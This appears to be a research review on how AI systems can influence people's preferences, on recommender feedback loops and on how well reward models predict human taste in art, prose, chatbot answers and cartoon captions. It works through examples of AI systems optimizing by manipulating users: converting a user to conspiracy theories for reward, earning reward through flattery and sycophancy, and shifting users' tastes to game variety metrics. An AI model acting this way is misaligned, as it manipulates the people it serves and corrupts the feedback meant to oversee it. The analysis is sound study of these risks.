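Suppose the arrows for slapstick and wordplay are at right angles, and a user's taste is halfway between them. The user then likes each equally, at 0.71. Alternating between the two keeps the taste in place, because each showing undoes the turn caused by the one before. Showing only slapstick would raise liking for it toward 1, so a developer who looked only at ratings would choose that.

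If the user's initial taste is known and the available content is varied enough, the algorithm can find a mix of content that leaves the taste approximately unchanged. But learning the initial taste is harder than usual, because showing someone an item to see whether they like it also changes how much they like it.

### Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Processes

Lock-in may not harm the user, who in the opening example ends up enjoying the first style far more than at the start. The difficulty of judging harm is clearer if the second style is an acquired taste, so that each showing of it closes 30% of the gap to 1, while each showing of the first still closes 10%. The table gives the total enjoyment from ten showings of one style, judged in three ways.

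| Taste used to judge all ten showings | First style | Second style |
|---|---|---|
| The user's taste at the start | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| The user's taste at the moment of each showing | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| The user's taste at the end | 8.4 | 9.8 |

The starting taste favors the first style, and the other two standards favor the second. More data about the user would not settle which standard to use.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for cases where people's preferences change and the AI can influence them. Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to the system, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores each step.

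A Dynamic Reward MDP adds the person's cognitive state, θ, to an ordinary MDP. This state covers tastes, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects judgment. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world, so the same person can score the same step differently at different times. A problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no way of acting is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

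Developers could treat θ as part of the state of the world, but they would still have to decide which reward function to score with. If they assume that preferences are fixed, they make this choice without noticing, and it depends on how they happen to collect feedback.

A recommender trained on clicks over a long period is close to the second row of the table, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's taste at that moment. Reinforcement learning raises the total reward by any means that works, including making the user easier to please.

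In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first exposure converts him and scores −100, and each later one scores +100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead gets the most reward by converting Bob, although he would have objected at the start.

Training a reward model once and then optimizing against it for a long time is closer to the first row. This can lock in the tastes people had when developers collected the data, even if those tastes would otherwise have changed. It can also make people unhappy with the result. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system guided by his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

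Standard RLHF for language models can resemble the third row, because people judge an answer after reading it. Anything in the answer that makes them judge it more favorably then earns reward, including flattery and a false air of authority.

### How far ahead the system plans

One remedy is to stop the system from planning ahead. In the acquired-taste example, a system that plans for one or two showings picks the first style. Over three showings the second style wins by 1.80 to 1.78, so a system that plans for three would start cultivating a taste for it.

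Carroll and colleagues found that a longer planning horizon makes slow forms of influence possible and gives a system more time to make up for any initial loss from influencing someone, as in Bob's case. But a longer horizon can also reveal harms that a shortsighted system would miss. Clickbait, for example, gets attention today but makes users trust the recommendations less tomorrow, so only a system that looks beyond the next click has a reason to avoid it.

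They also proved a result for a simple class of problems in which a person has two possible reward functions, the change between them is irreversible, and actions have predictable effects. If the system can earn a higher long-run average of real-time reward after the change than without it, then every optimal strategy with a long enough horizon influences the person.

Short horizons do not prevent influence either. The system in the opening example accounts only for the next showing, but it still turns a user's slight preference into a strong one without planning to.

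### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that developers might give a system when preferences can change.

| Objective | Taste that judges the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's taste at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's taste at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being influenced |
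| Initial reward | The person's taste at the start | Can lock in old tastes or leave the person dissatisfied later |
| Natural shifts reward | The tastes the person would have developed without the system | Can still favor influence, and gives up on helping tastes improve |
| Constrained real-time reward | Taste at each moment, but the system may not alter how tastes develop | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |
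| Myopic reward | Taste at the next step only | Allows quick influence such as clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One taste chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it, and the system may still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every taste the person could come to have | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |

ParetoUD, the researchers' proposal, requires a strategy to be at least as good as inaction when judged by every possible taste. Among the strategies that qualify, it selects one for which no other is better by some tastes and at least as good by the rest. In Bob's case, inaction is the only strategy that qualifies.

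The cautious objectives work poorly for matters of taste. If seeing a style always changes how much people like it, constrained real-time reward would stop the system in the opening example from showing either style. In the same example, ParetoUD would allow both styles if the user always prefers some text to none, but it wouldn't determine which to show.

The mathematics also doesn't fully capture whether influence seems acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story behind an example can change that judgment even when the numbers stay the same. The acquired taste in the table, for instance, could be for difficult poetry that rewards patience or for padded prose that readers merely get used to. Many people would welcome the first change and resent the second.

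These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. They also assume that developers know every possible reward function and how people move between them, which makes the problem easier than it is in practice. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends with changing preferences without a theory of how to do it.

They acknowledge that their framework cannot directly express what people want their future tastes to be. Kanwal and Tran (2026) make such wishes central in *Constructive Alignment*. They distinguish short-term wants from goals, identity and values, and propose that developers govern how preferences develop instead of satisfying current ones. Among other conditions, people should endorse the changes on reflection, and the changes should not result from manipulation. This gives a reason to treat poetry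 and padding differently, but developers would still need a way to tell real endorsement from approval that the system has produced.

### Simulated recommenders

Other researchers have simulated populations of users to study feedback loops, in which a system's outputs shape the user behavior it is next trained on. Most of this work concerns recommenders, which choose among existing items.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated 100 users, with ten new items arriving at each step. Users had a good but imperfect idea of what they would enjoy, and were more likely to choose items near the top of the list. The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on the users' true preferences. They either trained each recommender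 once, halfway through, or retrained it at every step after a short initial period.

The researchers measured similarity between two users with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both have chosen divided by the number that at least one has chosen. If two people have chosen ten items each and share five, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. They paired each user with the user the system rated most similar, and compared the pair's index with its value under ideal recommendations.

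When recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than they would have under ideal recommendations, then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than ideal recommendations did, without a matching gain in enjoyment. Users who got less enjoyment tended to be those whose choices had become most like their partner's. In a preliminary test, reweighting the training data to correct for earlier recommendations made users less alike and raised their enjoyment.

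In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) started with about a million real ratings of 3,706 movies by 6,040 people. They ran three recommenders for 20 rounds. In each round, simulated users picked movies from their recommendations, a formula generated their ratings, and the recommender trained on the enlarged data.

The recommended movies became more popular on average, and the recommenders covered less of the catalog. Users' profiles moved steadily further from their original mix of genres. The profiles of men and women also became more alike, mainly because women's profiles moved toward the overall average. Women had supplied only a quarter of the ratings, so men's choices had more influence on everyone's recommendations.

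### Individual and collective variety

A recommender can broaden what each person consumes while narrowing what the population consumes. Suppose three people each listen to only one band, and each to a different one. If a recommender leads them all to split their time between the same two bands, each person hears two bands instead of one, but the group hears two instead of three.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found this pattern with Amazon purchase histories. They used 2,191 customers and 1,561 product categories, and simulated two years of purchases with monthly retraining. An adoption rate, which they varied from 0 to 1, set how often customers chose from the recommender's list of 20 instead of choosing for themselves.

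They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly and approaches 1 when they are concentrated on a few items. As adoption rose from 0 to 1, the average individual coefficient fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender, which means that individual customers' purchases became more evenly spread on average. Across the population, purchases generally became more concentrated, and collective diversity fell by up to 28%.

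Whether the feedback loop made simulated customers more alike depended on the recommender. LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories at full adoption and raised the similarity between customers by 110%. NeuMF, the most accurate recommender, lowered similarity by up to 33% and left collective variety about the same as without recommendations.

Four months later, the same team revised its finding on individual variety in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,021 Amazon customers and added 366 users of the music service Last.fm. As before, people who relied more on recommendations often had more evenly spread consumption at the end of the simulations, especially on Last.fm. But tracking the simulations month by month showed that individual variety fell at every adoption rate. Heavy users of recommendations started with more variety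 and then lost it, as the others did.

The collective effects were larger on Amazon than on Last.fm. On Amazon, one recommender raised the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, and some recommenders more than doubled the similarity between customers. On Last.fm, the collective coefficient changed little, and similarity rose by at most about 15%.

The two papers are compatible because the first compares people who use recommendations a lot with people who don't, while the second compares people with their earlier selves. However, the later result doesn't show that recommendations cause the narrowing. The adoption rates included zero, at which simulated users ignore the recommender. At least part of the narrowing must come from the rule for choosing without recommendations, which draws 40% of the options from generally popular items and another 40%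 from the user's own past favorites.

The measure of individual variety also has a weakness, because it counts only items that a person has already bought and measures how evenly purchases are spread among them, not how many there are. Someone who buys coffee ten times and soap ten times gets a coefficient of 0, the best possible, while someone who buys coffee 11 times and nine other products once each gets 0.45, despite buying five times as many kinds of product. In the Last.fm simulations, some of the apparent gain in variety came from listeners dividing their attention more evenly among artists they already knew.

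Even a good measure of variety can reward the wrong thing. Curmei and colleagues designed a recommender that showed only items in the direction a user's taste had just moved. By deliberately moving the user's taste around, it scored higher than a standard recommender on both variety and average rating.

### Taste and the record of taste

None of these population simulations shows that recommendations change what people enjoy. Chaney and colleagues assume that preferences are fixed, so their simulated users become more alike only in what they choose. A feedback loop can therefore narrow behavior even if nobody's taste changes. Developers who used that behavior as preference data could mistake the effects of their own system for a shared taste.

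Mansoury and colleagues state that they measured changes in the system's record of users' preferences, not in the preferences themselves. Their simulated users choose from a list by position alone, so they accept whatever the recommender puts first, whereas a real person could ignore a list they disliked.

In the Amazon and Last.fm simulations, the formula for unaided choice uses an item's popularity, the user's general habits and random noise. It has no term for how much a particular user likes a particular item. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out novelty-seeking, which could lead users to rotate among items instead of getting locked in. Starting from real purchases makes the initial conditions realistic but doesn't confirm the rule that generates the next two years of simulated choices.

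Taste itself changes in some models, such as those of Jiang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues. These two reach opposite conclusions because one assumes that success increases interest and the other that repetition causes boredom. Each conclusion follows from its assumption, but only experiments on people can establish which assumption holds for jokes or prose, how large the effect is and how long it lasts.

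Those experiments also have to account for the possibility that exposure reveals tastes instead of changing them. *How do you know you won't like it* (2026) presents an economic model in which people have fixed preferences but must discover them by trying things. As they do, their judgments can shift and seem inconsistent, much as if their tastes were changing.

What people learn about their own tastes depends on what they are shown. Someone who hears only jokes that are both dark and political can't tell which quality makes them laugh. They would learn little from more of these jokes, but a dark joke about something other than politics would help. A system that keeps showing people similar items can therefore leave them mistaken about their tastes without changing those tastes.

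The two explanations call for different remedies. If the user in the opening example always had the capacity to enjoy the first style at 0.84, the ten showings helped the user discover this, and the system's mistake was never showing the second style. If the showings created the liking, the system changed the user. A single rising curve is consistent with both explanations, but researchers could distinguish them by randomly assigning people to see different styles first and then letting everyone try both at length. If people are discovering fixed tastes, the groups should end up with similar average ratings for each style. If exposure forms their tastes, the averages could remain different.

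## Rating studies of pictures, prose and chatbot answers

Researchers measure how much of people's taste is private by splitting ratings into three parts: shared taste, on which raters agree; private taste, which differs between people but recurs when the same person rates the same item again; and noise, which does not recur.

### How the split works

A simple model of one person's rating of one picture is

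rating = rater's average + picture's shared appeal + rater's private liking for it + noise

The rater's average reflects how generously someone scores pictures and has no effect on which ones they prefer. The other three parts explain why one person's ratings vary from picture to picture. Suppose shared taste accounts for 30% of this variation, private taste for 30% and noise for 40%.

If everyone rates each picture once, two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. This correlation comes only from shared taste, which therefore accounts for 30% of the variation in ratings. The other 70% could be private taste, noise or any mixture of the two.

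When people rate the pictures a second time, each person's two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.60, because both shared and private taste carry over. Subtracting the 0.30 due to shared taste leaves 0.30, so private taste accounts for 30% of the variation in ratings, and the remaining 40% must be noise.

These shares limit how well any score can predict a rating. A perfect universal score, equal to each picture's shared appeal, has a correlation of √0.30, or 0.55, with one person's ratings. A perfect personal score, which adds that person's private liking, reaches √0.60, or 0.77.

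Researchers usually test reward models on choices between two outputs. If all the parts are normally distributed, a score that has correlation ρ with a person's ratings has probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π of picking the item that the person rates higher. The table applies this formula to the example.

| What predicts one person's choice | Correlation with that person's ratings | Correct predictions on random pairs |
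|---|---|---|
| Another person's ratings | 0.30 | 60% |
| Perfect universal score | 0.55 | 68% |
| The same person's earlier ratings | 0.60 | 70% |
| Perfect personal score | 0.77 | 78% |

A reward model that gives each output one score may therefore be unable to exceed 68% accuracy. The limit is much higher for predicting a crowd's average, because averaging 50 people's ratings cancels most of the private taste and noise. The perfect universal score then picks the winner 93% of the time, so a reward model that looks mediocre when tested on individuals can look excellent when tested on averages.

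### Faces, landscapes and art

Hönekopp (2006), in *Once more*, separated private taste from shared taste in three experiments on facial beauty and found that private taste was about as powerful as shared taste. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* also reports that the two contribute similarly to judgments of facial attractiveness. Psychologists once thought that people largely share standards of facial beauty, partly because studies of faces reported high values of Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability. But alpha measures the reliability of the average rating, so it can be high even when individuals agree only slightly.

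Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used Hönekopp's method to compare faces with abstract paintings. They asked 95 women, mostly psychology students, to rate 100 male faces and 100 paintings on a seven-point scale, and to do so again a week later. About half of the women rated according to their own taste, with these results:

| Source of variation in ratings | Faces | Abstract paintings |
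|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 44.7% | 15.9% |
| Private taste | 25.7% | 46.5% |
| Differences between raters' averages | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Differences between the two sessions | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Noise | 18.2% | 22.6% |

Setting aside differences in raters' average scores, private taste made up 36% of stable taste for faces and 74% for paintings. These figures imply that a perfect universal score would correlate at 0.71 with one woman's ratings of faces but only 0.43 with her ratings of paintings. A perfect personal score would reach 0.89 for faces and 0.86 for paintings, so personalization could improve predictions far more for abstract art.

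The average correlation between two women's ratings of the paintings was only about 0.2, but Cronbach's alpha was 0.92. A developer who collected many ratings of each painting could therefore get a very reliable average that poorly predicts what any one person likes.

The other women rated the pictures as they thought people in general would. For faces, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the women who rated by their own taste. For paintings, the correlation was 0.64. When developers ask labelers to judge on behalf of other people, the labelers may likewise know the common standard much better for some kinds of work than for others.

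The method counts changes of taste as noise, which can distort the split. Memory can distort it too, because women who remembered and repeated their earlier answers would make private taste look larger than it is.

*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared people's responses to images of faces, landscapes, building exteriors, building interiors and artworks. People rated how pleasing they found the images and, in another task, pressed keys rapidly to keep their favorites on the screen. In both tasks, people agreed most about faces, followed by landscapes, and very little about architecture or art, according to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018).

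*The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022), a review of this research, puts agreement between people at 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for art. Vessel and colleagues found that each person's own ratings were about equally consistent in every domain, so careless rating cannot explain the low agreement on art. The researchers suggest that faces and landscapes matter to everyone in similar ways, while responses to buildings and paintings depend more on people's own experiences.

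*Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* found that private taste made up 59% to 75% of stable taste in voices, depending on the style. The share was 61% for lullabies and 74% for pop singing.

These percentages for faces, art and voices depend on how the study is designed. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports more shared taste when people answer yes or no than when they use a multi-point scale, and when the faces are more diverse. If the items are all much alike, they differ little in shared appeal, so raters have little to agree on. The same may be true when a model writes many similar answers to one prompt, so percentages measured on varied pictures may not apply to those answers.

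Some items divide people much more than others. In *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024) assembled two sets of four images with average beauty ratings of about 3.5 to 4 on a seven-point scale. Ratings of a bookshop, reeds, a farm and a house clustered in the middle of the scale, while ratings of a bull terrier, tacos, an abstract painting and a coral reef peaked at both ends.

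The researchers looked for extreme cases, but the cases they found show that real images, like the four jokes, can violate the condition under which the Borda count matches mean enjoyment. A reward model trained on average ratings would not distinguish the two sets.

### Two tests of taste in prose

Researchers studying prose have mostly measured how well reward models predict people's choices, without asking the same readers to judge the same pieces again. So their results don't show how much of the disagreement is private taste.

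Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested whether reward models can recognize the better of two texts when neither has obvious mistakes. They built WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in eight genres, written by 20 language models. An automatic filter first removed about 15% of the texts for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the prompt. Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, then scored texts from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators favored the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too different.

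Four reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7% accuracy, and 14 general language models used as judges averaged 53.9%. Guessing would give 50%. One reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese.

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained and tested reward models using votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt. The training set had 43,827 pairs of stories posted before 2023, and the test set had 2,480 later pairs. Each story had at least ten upvotes, and the researchers removed pairs with close totals. They also required the winning story to be the more recent one, so that it couldn't have won just by being online longer. Finally, they balanced the pairs so that longer stories won no more often than shorter ones.

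These precautions made a large difference. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting time still scored only about 65% on the test. One trained with the timing rule but no correction for length scored 70% and strongly preferred longer stories. Raw votes therefore depend on much more than how good readers thought a story was.

| Kind of judge | Accuracy on annotators' choices (Ying and colleagues) | Accuracy on Reddit votes (Fein and colleagues) |
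|---|---|---|
| Reward models that only output a score | 47% to 63% | 78% for the best |
| Reward models that write reasoning first | 50% to 82% | 72% |
| General language models as judges | 42% to 69% | 58% to 73% |

The two tests differ in their reward models and raters as well as their writing. Fein and colleagues trained their reward models on votes from the Reddit forum that supplied the test, while Ying and colleagues tested existing reward models on a standard those models had not been trained to apply. Reddit totals combine many people's votes, which removes much of the individual taste and noise. The three annotators in Ying and colleagues' test leave more of both. Requiring two of the three to agree helps little, because even three random votes between two options always produce a majority. Ties in the scores make the rule only somewhat stricter.

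Near-chance accuracy on WritingPreferenceBench therefore doesn't prove that reward models can't learn literary taste. One ordinary reward model reached 62.6% on the English pairs, which is far above chance for a test of that size. Two others are listed with identical English results in seven of the eight genres. This suggests a copying error, so the average of 52.7% may be slightly wrong.

The reported swings between genres also call for caution. One reward model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another scored 81.8%, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence that the models rely on superficial cues. But nearly all the accuracies for that genre are multiples of 1/11, so the test probably contained only 11 pairs. On a test that small, random guessing would typically score about 15 points above or below 50%.

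The Reddit reward model also did poorly at predicting other people's preferences. Fein and colleagues tested it on five other collections of writing preferences, many of them involving edited or machine-written text. It scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the rest. They also had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked paid readers to compare the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. Readers chose the highest-scoring story 56.4% of the time. This is a modest result given that each pair had the widest score gap available for its prompt, although stories by two closely related models may have differed little in quality.

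### Whether written reasoning helps a reward model

Ying and colleagues conclude that judging subjective writing may require explicit reasoning, but Fein and colleagues found that training a reward model to write out its reasoning lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%.

Most of the support for reasoning in the first case comes from a single reward model. The other two that wrote out their reasoning scored between 50% and 63%, about the same as the better ordinary ones. The reward models also differed in other ways, so something other than reasoning may explain the best one's success. Among the general language models that served as judges, reasoning ability was almost unrelated to accuracy (a correlation of 0.08).

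The Reddit experiment isolates the effect better, because the researchers trained reward models on the same pairs with and without written explanations. But GPT-4.1 wrote those explanations, and it was only 70% accurate on the test. The reward models may have learned its mistaken reasons along with its good ones, which would explain why their accuracy was close to GPT-4.1's. The result is evidence against copying another model's explanations, but it doesn't show whether a reward model could benefit from reasoning it developed by being rewarded for correct predictions.

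### Preferences that people cannot put into words

Written reasoning can only help with qualities that a model can describe. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of people's preference depends on qualities a model can't describe. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, has 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments from seven fields: mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humor. The judgments are real decisions such as votes, prizes and acceptances, which they divided into 42 prediction tasks.

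For each task they built three predictors:

- **Checkable:** computer programs measure features of the text, such as whether code passes its tests.
- **Describable:** a language model also scores the text on criteria stated in words, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when read aloud.
- **Full:** a language model trains directly on the texts and the decisions, and also receives the scores on the criteria.

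The researchers call the full predictor's advantage over the describable one the articulability gap. They measure performance by AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen successful text above an unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5. For votes on r/WritingPrompts, the describable predictor reached 0.665 and the full one 0.792. The describable predictor therefore achieved 57% of the full predictor's gain over guessing (0.165 of 0.292), leaving a gap of 43%.

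Part of a gap like this can come from cues unrelated to quality, such as the time of posting. As the researchers corrected for more of these cues, the full predictor's score on the Reddit stories fell toward 0.73. If the describable predictor's score stayed the same, the gap would shrink to about 28%. Finding more criteria would not close the gap. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the describable predictor's score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimate that an unlimited search would raise it only to 0.668.

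Criteria stated in words captured at least 85% of predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humor, fiction and academic peer review. Individual tasks varied more, with gaps of up to 26% in mathematics and 28% in coding. Checkable features captured between 13% and 80% of predictable preference. Even in mathematics, automatic correctness checks hardly predicted which answers people accepted on a question-and-answer site.

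The gap was also smallest when experts picked the best works from a pool and largest when a community voted. In fiction, the criteria accounted for everything predictable about experts' best-of lists but only 57% of what was predictable about crowd ratings. When the researchers fitted separate criteria for each kind of Reddit story, the gap stayed almost exactly the same. This is some evidence against the explanation that a crowd contains groups with opposing criteria, which a single list of criteria cannot represent.

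Two people read texts that the full predictor had rated highly but the describable predictor had not. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. People can name these qualities, but it's hard to write instructions that let a language model recognize them reliably.

This matters for developers who train models against written criteria. In one test, researchers had each predictor choose the best text from groups of real ones, such as stories written for the same prompt. The full predictor picked the crowd's choice more often, by 6 percentage points for Reddit stories and 17 for citations of academic papers.

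They then tested texts written by language models. On average, the text that the full predictor ranked first was at about the 70th percentile by the stated criteria, while the text that ranked first by the stated criteria was at only about the 60th percentile by the full predictor. Choosing by the stated criteria therefore lost more of the unstated preference than choosing by the full predictor lost of the stated criteria. For a prompt about a necromancer, the stated criteria favored a scene between a master and an apprentice with plenty of dialogue and rising tension, while the full predictor favored a first-person account with a distinctive voice and no dialogue.

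No one rated the machine-written texts in this second test, so both predictors could be wrong about what readers would like. The researchers also only selected among finished texts and did not train a model on either predictor. Training would optimize for the criteria much more strongly than selection does.

Spangher and colleagues measure only shared preference. Their data don't show how the same person would decide a second time, so they combine noise and personal taste in one leftover term. They report that written criteria capture 85% of predictable preference for jokes on Reddit. That is 85% of what the full predictor could learn about the crowd's votes, and individual readers could still disagree about nearly every joke.

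### Chatbot answers and the 66% limit

Chatbot users usually judge answers by themselves, so predicting their choices means predicting what each individual will choose. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) covers 50,769 such choices by members of the public in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person talked to two anonymous chatbots about any subject they liked, compared them on four qualities, such as task performance and communication style, and then named an overall winner. Prolific sells access to panels of paid raters, so it has a commercial interest in showing that developers cannot replace human judgment with automatic predictions.

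Prolific's best predictors, which used features such as length, structure, flattery and quality scores from a language model, were correct about 66% of the time. Asking a language model to read both conversations and pick the winner changed accuracy by about one percentage point, even when the model was also given the rater's earlier reasoning. Looking for hidden groups of raters with different preferences did not help.

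In another attempt, researchers showed a language model which chatbot had won and asked it to explain why. They turned its explanations into features, such as whether an answer committed to a recommendation, and had the conversations scored on them without revealing the winner. Adding these features lowered prediction accuracy by 1.4 points. The explanations sounded convincing but had no predictive value, which is another reason to be wary of reward models that learn from reasons written after the outcome is known.

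The 66% limit is compatible with very different amounts of private taste. If the predictors had found a perfect universal score, shared taste would account for about 23% of the variation, by the formula from the start of this section. People who judged the same pair again would then repeat their choice only 57% of the time if the rest were all noise, and every time if it were all private taste. The predictors may also have missed some shared taste. Prolific plans to ask people to repeat the same comparisons but has not yet done so.

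Prolific also reports that one underlying factor explains 65% of the variation in people's five ratings, and suggests that this is why prediction accuracy stops at 66%. The similarity between the two percentages is weak evidence for a limit on accuracy, because they measure different things. Guessing is right 50% of the time but explains none of the variation.

### Judging styles and demographics

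People were more consistent in how they judged than in anything that helped predict the winner. In about 42% of choices, people rated the overall winner higher on all or nearly all of the four qualities. In another 41%, they rated it higher on only some qualities and tied on the rest. In the remaining 17%, they rated the loser higher on at least one quality. Prolific divided these three groups into finer patterns, and people who had shown a pattern once were on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to show it again with different chatbots.

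This could be a stable difference in what people value. It could also be a difference in how they fill in forms, since some people may give the winner top marks for everything without considering each quality. Such a habit would be like a rater's generosity with points, which is stable but doesn't affect which pictures that person prefers.

Prolific reports in its summary that age, country, education and ethnicity explained only about 1% of the differences in how people judged. In its detailed results, it applies the 1% figure to how much people wrote in their comments, and reports a similarly weak link between demographics and judging style. Small differences can still add up across thousands of people, and some chatbots ranked three or four places higher in one country than in the other. But for a developer who wants to personalize answers, a user's age and country would be a poor substitute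 for knowing what that user has liked before.

### The reward for sycophancy

Prolific also tested whether people reward sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. Across all the data, an answer one standard deviation more sycophantic than its rival had 1.33 times the odds of winning, so it would win an otherwise even match 57% of the time instead of 50%. After Prolific adjusted for each chatbot's overall strength, the odds ratio fell to 1.12, or a 53% win rate. The corresponding ratio for how well an answer achieved the user's goal was 1.28, so people rewarded usefulness more than sycophancy.

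Adjusting for chatbot strength lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.12, which implies that the chatbots that won more often also tended to score higher for sycophancy. Prolific instead attributes the higher unadjusted figure to weak chatbots that happen to be sycophantic. If that were right, sycophancy would be associated with losing, and the adjustment would have raised the ratio.

The adjusted figure may understate how much flattery helps a chatbot win votes. A chatbot that wins votes by flattering everyone looks stronger overall, so the adjustment attributes some of those votes to strength. The sycophancy scores also come from a language model, which may score warmth as flattery. Still, both estimates are above 1, and a reward model trained on these choices could learn to favor flattery.

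### Subjective votes on LMArena

LMArena is a public website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) analyzed 10,794 votes on creative or everyday requests that did not depend on technical accuracy. Users named a winner 79% of the time. Two annotators reviewed 50 of the comparisons and found both answers acceptable in 92%, so most losing answers probably lost on taste rather than on serious mistakes.

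Seven existing reward models predicted the users' choices with average accuracies between 60% and 69%, close to the limit that Prolific found with different people and methods. The most accurate model scored 84% on RewardBench 2, a test that puts more weight on correctness.

Jia and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to suggest why someone might prefer each answer. They then sorted the reasons into two groups by meaning, to see whether reasons for preferring the winning answers would separate from reasons for preferring the losing ones. The groups matched the winning and losing answers no better than chance. For example, some votes fitted a preference for long, detailed answers, and others for short, direct ones. The researchers conclude that people have no unified preference on subjective questions, and they then built reward models that users can customize.

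Conflicting reasons can also come from a single user, who might want a long answer about planning a trip and a short one about choosing a gift. The reasons were also GPT-4o's guesses, and sorting them into two groups is a crude test that could easily pick up differences in subject rather than taste. The LMArena votes are consistent both with users who have different tastes and with users who share a taste that depends on the question. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need several people to each judge the same pair of answers more than once.

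## Rating studies of humor

Each caption in *The New Yorker*'s weekly contest gets dozens or hundreds of ratings, which makes the contest a better source of evidence about shared taste than chatbot votes. Zhang and colleagues collected about 284 million ratings from 365 contests, which drew an average of about 6,000 captions and 780,000 ratings each.

The magazine's staff first remove entries that are offensive or not humorous, and an algorithm then chooses which of the rest to show voters. It favors captions that have scored well so far but also shows those with too few ratings to judge. The top 5% of captions received an average of 821 ratings each, and the bottom half received about 85. The method spares voters a long run of weak jokes and measures the best captions more precisely. But a caption that some people would love can stop being shown if the first few voters dislike it.

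The average ratings also don't show how much voters agree. A caption would get 1.82, the average for the ten best in a contest, if 82% of voters found it somewhat funny and the rest found it unfunny, or if 41% found it funny and 59% found it unfunny.

### Picking the crowd's favorites

Zhang and colleagues tested how well judges could recognize which captions the crowd liked. For each of 200 contests, they took the captions ranked 1 to 10 and those ranked 1,000 to 1,009. Judges compared either one caption from each group or all ten from each. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

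| Judge | Accuracy with one caption from each group | Accuracy with ten captions from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Paid crowd workers | 61% to 62% | 58% to 59% |
| GPT-4 models | 61% to 67% | 63% to 78% |
| A former cartoon editor of the magazine | Not tested | 94% |

The workers did badly even though the captions were far apart in rank. Each worker was trying to match the average of many people's ratings, and the workers may also have had different tastes from the contest's voters because they came from Prolific's panel. The editor had the easier version of the task for someone with consistent taste, because one odd caption matters less in a group of ten. But the workers and GPT-4 models saw the same groups and did much worse than the editor.

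The researchers then asked judges to compare the ten top-ranked human captions with captions by Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model in early 2024. Six crowd workers chose Claude's captions 35.4% of the time, the editor chose them 1.6% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers used as an automatic judge, chose them 54.4% of the time.

Claude 3 Opus is now several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence of how funny current models are. They still show how much the result depends on the judge. If developers had trained a model on GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, they would have concluded that it already wrote slightly better captions than the contest's best, although the editor almost never judged its captions to be better.

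The researchers had a good reason to choose GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, because it matched the crowd's ranking of captions better than the workers did. But that test used only captions written by people, so a judge can pass it and still overrate captions written by AI models.

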